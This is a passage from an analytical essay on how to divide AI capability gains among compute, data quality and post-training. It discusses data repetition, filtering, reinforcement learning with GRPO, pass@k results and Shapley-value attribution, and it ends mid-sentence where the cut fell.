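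About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The 2023 formula rules this out because the value it assigns to an extra pass is never negative. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise reports that each additional pass does more damage than the last. These results are for pretraining. In fine-tuning on long worked solutions, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that several passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set at the same compute.

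### Filters that stop helping

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions. They started with a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps about 10 percent of them. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond 450 million examples, when training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool produced better results.

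The best level of filtering also changed with the number of examples. The researchers estimate that, for the image benchmark ImageNet, it was best to keep the top 10 percent of pairs up to about 100 million examples, the top 20 percent from there to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. They warn that the switch to looser filtering might come later in a larger pool, because their training method compares pairs with one another and a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons.

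Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a similar test on language models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They shrank the filtered versions in proportion, so a small experiment runs short of filtered text as a large run would.

The researchers tested five filters on the smallest sample. The loosest kept 50 percent of the tokens and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2 percent. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. It eventually beat all five filters for models with 330 million parameters or more, but showed no sign of catching up with four of them for the 15-million-parameter model. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but it still lost to the unfiltered sample when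 the researchers gave it 100 million.

Repetition alone does not explain why the small model failed to benefit. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle bad text separately from good text, whereas a small model has to use the same parameters for both. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks. Adding a junk task does no harm if the model has enough capacity for the tasks, but otherwise the tasks interfere with each other. In another test, they added web documents with the words in random order. This hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them.

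For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, the paper projects that training on unfiltered text would start to beat training on text filtered by RefinedWeb, which keeps 13 percent of it, at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs it cites. This projection is much less certain than the experiments because it extends to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested, and some of the crossing points it relies on are also extrapolations. Two projection methods gave similar answers, but both used the same crossing points, so their agreement adds little support.

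Filtering still helps at ordinary compute budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared filtered and randomly chosen web text in training runs of 172 billion tokens, and the models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks. Forethought therefore treats filtering as an improvement whose gain shrinks with compute. That seems right for a fixed filter, but a developer can loosen the filter as compute grows, so the gain from the best available filter should shrink more slowly.

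### Why dataset rankings often hold across scales

Developers routinely choose training data by testing candidates on small models, and there is good evidence that the rankings usually hold for larger ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. When they compared every pair of datasets, the one that did better with a 150-million-parameter model also did better with the largest model about 80 percent of the time.

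*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models similarly, even when their compute differs 175-fold. In some settings, however, the effects were no longer similar when the small model was much smaller.

These results conflict less with the filtering studies than they seem to, because the studies increase scale in different ways. Magnusson and colleagues gave every model 100 tokens per parameter, so their largest models, with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. One of their datasets has 2.3 trillion tokens, and most of the others are probably large enough to need little repetition, so they mainly compared the quality of fresh text. Mohri and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters, but on a fixed and much smaller pool, until the models had nothing new to learn from the filtered versions.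 In the invented example, the first study corresponds to staying near the top row of the table, and the second to moving down it.

A ranking from small runs on fresh text is a reasonable guide to a large run that will also see mostly fresh text, but a poor guide to one that will exhaust the filtered corpus. This is a practical concern because DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, which Mohri and colleagues note is less than the recommended amount for a trillion-parameter model.

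With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so the 80 percent figure means that about 60 predictions were wrong. Some of these errors are surely noise, since for some datasets accuracy varied by as much as 2 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. But others may be real reversals, since Magnusson and colleagues also observed that the trend lines of different datasets often cross. Other reversals come from poor tuning. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation between small-model and large-model rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

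### Why loss alone cannot compare datasets

When researchers compare two architectures, they can train both on the same text and compare losses on more of it. With two datasets, there is no neutral choice of test text. An invented example shows the difficulty:

| | Loss on web pages | Loss on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on web pages | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Model trained on textbooks | 3.5 | 2.7 |

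When each model is tested on text from its own corpus, the textbook model has the lower loss, 2.7 against 3.0. But the two tests are not equally hard, because some text is easier to predict. A corpus that repeated a single sentence forever would give a loss near zero while teaching the model almost nothing. Using the same test for both models removes that problem, but the result then depends on which test is chosen. On a test that is half web pages and half textbooks, the textbook model has the lower loss, 3.1 against 3.2, but when the test is 80 percent web pages, the web model does better, with 3.08 against 3.34.

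For this reason, Muennighoff and colleagues compared filters by performance on 19 language tasks rather than by loss. Mohri and colleagues kept loss but measured it on three outside collections, one each of cleaned web pages, educational pages, and synthetic text. This strengthens their result, because these collections should favor the filtered data if they favor any. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

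The choice of benchmark also affects how valuable better data appears, since a filter can select pages that resemble the benchmark's questions. Differences between datasets also make it harder to predict a model's performance from compute. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that standard curves of loss against compute predict poorly when developers give better text more weight and repeat it, and that the errors grow at larger scales. It replaces compute with an estimate of the information a model has taken in, which depends on the quality of the text and how often the model has seen it.

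### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress," meaning whatever compute does not explain. Some AI researchers argue that most of this remainder, at least since about 2022, has come from better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers it quite plausible that data accounts for a large fraction of the measured efficiency gains.

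The argument starts from how little model designs have changed. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. On this view, the training data changed most. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also pay experts to write problems and worked solutions. The models have improved the way a student does after years of preparing for a particular exam.

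Patel and Han have since measured part of this by running almost exactly the experiment that supporters of the argument proposed. They found a larger gain from data (12.0x) than from recipes (3.7x). The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fit the exam analogy, since training on similar questions essentially erased the newer models' advantage.

But Patel and Han tested public web datasets on small models, not the expert demonstrations or purpose-built reinforcement learning tasks that are central to the argument. The gain they found from better data also may not hold at larger scales. Their oldest dataset has about 9 billion tokens, and by the 2023 formula it can never be worth more than about 150 billion fresh tokens, however many times it is repeated. In a run of several trillion tokens, a newer dataset could produce a better model just because it is larger. "Better data" can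 mean more text, cleaner text, or text that teaches something new, and the value of each may change differently with scale.

The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is much weaker evidence. Qwen3's dataset is also larger, so a model of the same size used more training compute, and its post-training was different too. Spending on data shows that developers expect better data to help, but doesn't measure how much it helped.

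Data's share of progress also depends on the period. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same text, so better data may explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between their total and the larger one from Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023. If it explained the whole gap, it would still account for only about 19 percent of the larger total in log terms. Both totals are very uncertain, but they suggest that better data did not account for most progress in the decade that included the move to the Transformer. It is much more plausible that it accounts for most progress since then.

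Even for recent years, "most" is hard to pin down. Supporters of the argument count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as one of the few big algorithmic advances, but they add that it depends on good training problems. The gain requires both the algorithm and the data, so calling it data progress is a choice of label.

### Who gets the credit for synthetic data

Synthetic data makes the labels even less clear, because another model has to generate it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion synthetic tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Suppose also that this model matches one trained on ordinary web text with ten times as much compute.

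The synthetic text came from a "teacher" model with 500 billion parameters. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher used 10²⁴ FLOP to write it, more than three times the cost of training the student. The teacher's own training, on 10 trillion tokens, took another 3 × 10²⁵. The gain from the data depends on which of these costs to include:

| Compute included | Total FLOP | Gain credited to data |
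|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10²³ | 10x |
| Training the student and writing the text | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3x |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.1x |

The top row applies to a developer who already has the text. The middle row applies to one who has a teacher but must still produce the text, and here most of the apparent data progress is compute spent on producing it. In the bottom row the method looks very inefficient, because the developer could have trained an ordinary model of the same ability with a tenth of the compute. That row overstates the inefficiency if the teacher also serves customers or generates text for other students. But then the developer has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to assign to this student, which is another joint cost with no natural division.

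Of the three rows, only the bottom one captures the capability that the student gains from a stronger model. A developer behind the frontier can keep improving this way as long as better teachers are available. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. It can still have its best model think for a long time about each answer and train the next model on the results, but that takes more compute.

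Forethought draws a related distinction between extracting good data from human experts and their work, and constructing data better than anything people have produced. It expects constructing such data to be harder and to require AI systems to use scarce compute. If so, data and compute will become harder to separate as models improve.

The choice of which compute to count also affects the filtering results. Mohri and colleagues did not train on synthetic data, but they suggest that adding it to the filtered text might raise the amount of compute at which unfiltered text does better, because the filtered corpus would take longer to run out. The developer would be using compute to generate text and so avoid repetition, and anyone who counted only the final training run would credit the whole benefit to data.

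## Why post-training gains depend on the base model

In the invented example, post-training added 2 points to the small old model and 20 to the large one. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this pattern because a model learns from its own attempts, and one that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. For a related reason, the gain should shrink again once the base model is strong enough.

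### What a group of attempts can teach

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same problem k times, then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that only the relative rewards within this group of attempts matter. If all k attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

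Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With eight attempts, this is about 0.8 percent when p is 0.001, 57 percent when p is 0.1, and 99 percent when p is 0.5. It then falls to 57 percent when p is 0.9 and 8 percent when p is 0.99.

The size of the gain also depends on how much room is left for improvement. In a simple invented model, training raises the log-odds of success at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate and p(1 − p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward. The success rate then rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². The table shows the effect of the same amount of training from different starting points.

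| Success rate before training | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Success rate after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 21 |
| 30% | 94% | 80% | 50 |
| 50% | 99% | 87% | 37 |
| 90% | 57% | 95% | 5 |

The exact gain from reinforcement learning depends on the assumed rule, but it must be small when the base model solves almost none or almost all of a benchmark's problems. A stronger base model therefore makes reinforcement learning more valuable on a hard benchmark and less valuable on an easy one, so the interaction between the base model and reinforcement learning can be positive or negative.

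A developer can partly make up for a weak base model by sampling more attempts per problem. If the model succeeds on 0.1 percent of attempts, going from 8 to 64 attempts per problem raises the share of groups with both successes and failures from 0.8 to about 6 percent, but takes eight times as much compute per problem.

### Two models with the same starting score

Post-training gains depend on more than the base model's success rate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown. Players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received identical training for 250 steps, but Qwen reached about 60 percent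 and Llama only 30.

The researchers traced the difference to behaviors that Qwen already had, especially checking its work and backtracking from failed approaches. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if that behavior appears in successful attempts. If a model backtracks in one attempt in a thousand, only about 0.4 percent of groups of four attempts will include an example.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on worked solutions that showed these habits. Llama then matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, and Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent.

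The researchers also changed the pretraining data. They continued pretraining one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, and another on the same amount of text with few of them. After reinforcement learning, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little. So a small amount of text roughly doubled the final score, but only when followed by reinforcement learning. Countdown is a narrow game that rewards trial and error, so other tasks may depend on other habits.

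In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in mathematics. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, it tended to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. It improved little, and on GSM8K it got worse, while Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially.

They then gave Llama more training on mathematical text and worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. Developers call this stage mid-training because it comes between pretraining and post-training. The best version of Llama, mid-trained on 220 billion tokens, matched Qwen after both had gone through reinforcement learning.

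Two of their results show that a base model's score can be a poor guide to how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they saved a model after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The last two versions had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterwards. An analyst who compared only the base models would conclude that the last 30 billion tokens had made almost no difference.

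For the other result, the researchers finished mid-training with long worked solutions, short ones or a mixture, and tested the three models on four mathematics benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on long solutions had the lowest average, 23.5 percent, against 25.5 for short solutions and 27.3 for the mixture. After reinforcement learning, it had the highest. If this reversal holds up, it is a crossover between data and post-training, which no change of unit can remove. But the final differences were small, and the model trained on long solutions also wrote longer answers, so some of its advantage may come from using more compute per answer.

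Gains from mid-training are also hard to assign to one cause. The definition used so far counts mid-training as post-training because it comes after pretraining. But it uses the same training objective as pretraining, and its benefit comes from better text, so a developer could reasonably count it as pretraining or as data.

### Gains from random rewards

If the base model already has the right habits, the rewards may hardly need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

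| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

If a coin flip decides each reward, almost every group of eight attempts gets mixed rewards, so training keeps changing the model even though the rewards carry no information about mathematics. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a reward to zero, the model did not change, as the formula predicts.

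They attribute this to GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the model, which has a bias that strengthens whatever the model already does often. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often wrote out a solution as Python code without running it. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in more than 90 percent afterwards. It was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent of the time otherwise.

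That shift can explain only part of the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same, moving from 65 to 90 percent code would have raised the score from 49.4 to 57.6, a gain of about 8 points. Even moving to 100 percent code would have added only 11.5 points. The rest of the 21.4-point gain must come from other changes.

Some of these gains may come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions that leaked into the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards activate memorized shortcuts. The original results partly support this. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, false and weak rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points,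 and correct rewards did clearly better.

The measured gain also depends on how researchers test the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model when the base gets a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves report that Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes gives it a high starting score. A poor prompt lowers the base model's score, and the lost points then look like a gain from post-training.

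The coin flip serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. For this model, replacing random rewards with correct ones added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. The OLMo2 models, by contrast, improved significantly only with correct rewards. A researcher measuring the contribution of correct feedback would therefore find that it accounts for a small share of the gain in one base model and nearly all of it in another.

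### New ability or more reliable ability

These results raise the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

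pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

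Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

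A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The result was the same in programming, which is a better test because a wrong program almost never passes every check. The researchers also tested whether the trained models fell behind only because their answers had become less varied. Adding randomness to restore the variety narrowed the gap a little but did not close it.

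*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the best explanation of why other studies did find new abilities. To control everything the models had seen, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty.

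On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the earlier study. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent and also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, did not produce these gains. The formula for mixed groups predicts this rise and fall.

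In another experiment, they put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story and varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple examples of these stories. At zero or 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new stories. At 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples had only two.

So both sides may be right about the problems they studied. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and coding problems well, so reinforcement learning on them mostly makes existing skills more reliable. It is more likely to produce new abilities on problems just beyond what the base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base. But the models in the controlled experiments were tiny, and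 Yue and colleagues tested open models with far less reinforcement learning than a frontier developer can use. They left open whether models trained with more of it would eventually overtake their base models.

Post-training can deserve credit for a solution even if the base model could already solve the problem, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer. A programmer with reliable tests could run the base model many times and keep whatever passes. A patient with a medical question has no such test, so they would benefit from post-training even if it added no new knowledge. Post-training's contribution can therefore be large at pass@1 and negative at pass@256 for the same two models.

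Copying from a stronger model, by contrast, can add new ability. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. But much of the new ability comes from the stronger model, which raises the same problem of assigning credit as synthetic data does.

### Does the gain grow with pretraining?

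If a stronger base model gains more from reinforcement learning, post-training should be worth more as developers spend more on pretraining. Forethought thinks this is likely, partly because small models level off at much lower performance than larger, longer-trained ones, but it considers the evidence inconclusive.

The most direct support comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fits one equation to both pretraining and post-training. Given the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster as reinforcement learning continued, while model size had a weaker effect. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. Pass@1 depended more directly on reinforcement learning and pass@k more on pretraining,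 which is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues.

Making a base model larger may not, by itself, increase its gain from post-training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, each pretrained on 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. The phrase "a stronger base model" is therefore too vague, because different ways of strengthening a base model can have different effects on post-training gains.

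Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at the same question across about 7,000 existing models. For each level of pretraining compute C, they estimated the score that 98 percent of post-trained models stay below, as a measure of what good post-training can achieve. An S-shaped curve fits these scores well:

attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

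Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the curve, and β controls how steeply it rises. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates are 83 percent on IFEval, 54 percent on MATH Level 5 and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro.

Base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training therefore accounts for much more of the final score in mathematics and instruction-following than in knowledge. This difference held across the range of compute in the data.

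The best scores after post-training also rose much more consistently with pretraining compute than the base models' own scores did, since some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute. This fits the *OctoThinker* result, in which extra training improved a model in a way that showed only after reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that recent post-training methods have helped large base models more than small ones. Adding newer models to the analysis raised the attainable score on MATH Level 5 mainly at high compute, with little improvement at the low end. But the newer models also had newer pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

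Another weakness of the data is that developers had submitted more than 600 models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but only a few dozen built on the 70-billion-parameter version. With so few attempts, the best known score for a large base model may be well below what it could reach, which would hide some of the interaction. Single results can also make a base model's potential look too high. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8 percent. Zhang, Jin and colleagues do not try to explain this result, but they used the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because of outliers like it.

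### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version, by up to 3 percent on a test of instruction-following and about 2 percent on standard benchmarks. On some tests it fell to the level of a model pretrained on half as many tokens.

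The last 0.7 trillion tokens therefore raised the base model's score but lowered the fine-tuned model's score, which is another crossover. Whether the extra pretraining counts as a gain or a loss depends on which of the two models an analyst measures.

Springer and colleagues explain this by the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its parameters. They pretrained small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens. At first, the improvement from pretraining outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage grew faster. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and at a fixed learning rate it too did more damage as pretraining got longer.

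The effect may not matter much for frontier models. OLMo-1B had trained on well over a hundred times the number of tokens recommended for its size. The researchers did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

Later work suggests that developers can reduce the damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model more sensitive to small changes. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced it by moving gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning, or by mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. If the amount of damage depends on how a developer moves between the two stages, neither stage is solely responsible for it.

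### Who gets the extra 25 points

Suppose a weak base model scores 10 percent and a strong one scores 30. The same post-training adds 5 points to the weak model and 30 to the strong one, bringing them to 15 and 60. Moving from the weak model without post-training to the strong model with it therefore adds 50 points. Of these, 20 come from the stronger base alone and 5 from post-training alone. The other 25 appear only when the two are combined.

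| Accounting rule | Credit to the stronger base | Credit to post-training | Treatment of the extra 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each change alone to the old model | 20 | 5 | Left out |
| Remove each change alone from the new model | 45 | 30 | Counted twice |
| Improve the base first, then post-train | 20 | 30 | All to post-training |
| Post-train first, then improve the base | 45 | 5 | All to the stronger base |
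| Average the last two rules | 32.5 | 17.5 | Split equally |
| Divide the total in proportion to the separate gains | 40 | 10 | 20 to the base, 5 to post-training |

Among the four rules that assign exactly 50 points, post-training's share ranges from 10 to 60 percent. Developers always pretrain before they post-train, but this doesn't justify counting the base improvement first, because the order describes how a developer builds one model, not how much each improvement mattered. That rule would give the extra 25 points to post-training even if the post-training method were years old and only the base model were new.

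Evidence about whether reinforcement learning brings out existing ability or creates new ability would not justify crediting all 25 points to either the base model or post-training. The strong base model scores only 30 without post-training, and the same post-training method adds only 5 points to the weak model.

Comparing two models with the same base avoids the choice. Pretraining loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, so comparing them comes close to this. But the size of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 still depended on having a base as good as GPT-4o's.

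The extra points can also disappear as base models improve. Suppose a third base model scores 90 percent, and the same post-training raises it to 95. Post-training adds 5 points to both the weakest and the strongest base, so there is no interaction across those two. Under every rule in the table, the better base gets 80 points of credit and post-training gets 5, or 6 percent of the total. An analyst who compared the weakest base only with the middle one could have given the same post-training as much as 60 percent.

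## Shapley values as a way to divide the gain

Two causes can be added in only two orders, and averaging over both gave the stronger base 32.5 points and post-training 17.5. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the general version of this rule in 1953. He was studying how players who earn something together should share it when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. A cause's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Several of the best-known attempts to divide AI progress among its causes use Shapley values.

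### The average over six orders

Three changes can be added in six orders. For the eight invented models, each row below gives the points a change adds at its place in the order.

| Order | Scale | Data | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, data, post-training | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Scale, post-training, data | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Data, scale, post-training | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Data, post-training, scale | 58 | 6 | 6 |
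| Post-training, scale, data | 38 | 30 | 2 |
| Post-training, data, scale | 58 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 37.2 | 16.2 | 16.7 |

Every row adds up to 70, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. A formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

share of cause i = sum over every T of [t! × (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T and i) − v(T)]

Here T is any set of the other causes, including the empty set, t is the number of causes in T, and n is the total number of causes. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in T come before i. With three causes, this fraction is 1/3 when T contains neither or both of the other two, and 1/6 when T contains one. Scale's share is therefore 20/3 + 29/6 + 38/6 + 58/3, or about 37.2.

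A third way to get these numbers makes it easier to see how the rule divides the 42 points of interaction. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives a formula that credits each cause with what it adds alone, plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to. Post-training gets its own 2 points, half of the 18 it shares with scale, half of the 4 it shares with data, and a third of the 11 that need all three causes. Its total is 2 + 9 + 2 + 3.7, or 16.7 points.

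### The four conditions

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two causes that always add the same amount, whatever else is present, get the same share.
- Null player: a cause that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, a cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two parts.

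To prove this, we can treat the 18 points of interaction between scale and post-training as a separate game, in which the score is 18 if both are present and zero otherwise. Data is a null player in this game and gets nothing. Scale and post-training are symmetric, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares are 9 points each. The same reasoning determines how to divide every other piece of the gain, and additivity requires us to sum the pieces, so only one rule satisfies the axioms.

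Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two." Without additivity, other rules also satisfy the remaining axioms. One such rule gives nothing to null players and divides the gain equally among the others. Scale, data and post-training would then get 23.3 points each, even though scale adds more than either of the other two in every setting.

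Additivity has a natural meaning for benchmarks. If an overall score is the plain average of a mathematics score and a coding score, a cause's Shapley value on the overall score is the average of its Shapley values on the two separate scores. That no longer holds if a developer converts the average to log-odds or uses an index that isn't a plain average.

Symmetry is harder to defend as a statement about causes. Splitting profit equally between two indispensable business partners seems fair, but splitting a capability gain equally between scale and post-training is only a convention, though a sensible one when there is no reason to prefer another.

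### What the average settles

The gains from adding each change alone to the old model sum to 28 points, and the losses from removing each one alone from the new model sum to 123. Shapley values always sum to exactly the total gain of 70 points, and they don't require anyone to choose an order for the changes. These are advantages over ablations, which researchers often report as if the results could be summed.

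The shares still depend on the unit used to measure the gain. In percentage points, scale gets 53.1 percent of the gain, data 23.1 percent and post-training 23.8 percent. In log-odds, the shares are 53.3, 24.3 and 22.4 percent. The differences are small here, but they reverse the order of data and post-training, even though both calculations use the same eight models.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as before. In the earlier example with a knowledge test and a mathematics test, scale and post-training did not interact, so each one's Shapley value equals its own effect. Post-training's share still ranges from 30 to 64 percent, depending on how the index weights the two tests.

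A Shapley value also doesn't measure the effect of any particular change. None of scale's four possible effects equals 37.2 points, and removing post-training from the new model would lower its performance by about twice post-training's share.

### Dividing progress on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the method to image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They wanted to explain the rise in ImageNet accuracy since AlexNet in 2012, using a dataset of published models with estimates of training compute and the number of training images. Replacing an old model's year, data and compute one at a time gives each a credit that depends on the order, so they averaged each one's credit over all the orders.

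Epoch AI summarized the result as roughly 45 percent from compute, 45 percent from better algorithms and 10 percent from more data. The shares for individual pairs of models vary widely around those figures:

| Pair of models | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

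When the researchers repeated the calculation in log-odds, the shares hardly changed, although the choice of unit can matter a great deal in principle. For AlexNet to ViT-e, the share credited to algorithms fell from 41.6 to 40.2 percent, and the share credited to data rose from 14.8 to 17.2 percent.

The choice of equation probably mattered more. The table requires scores for models such as a 2012 design trained with 2022 compute, which the dataset does not contain. Erdil and Besiroglu obtained these from a fitted equation:

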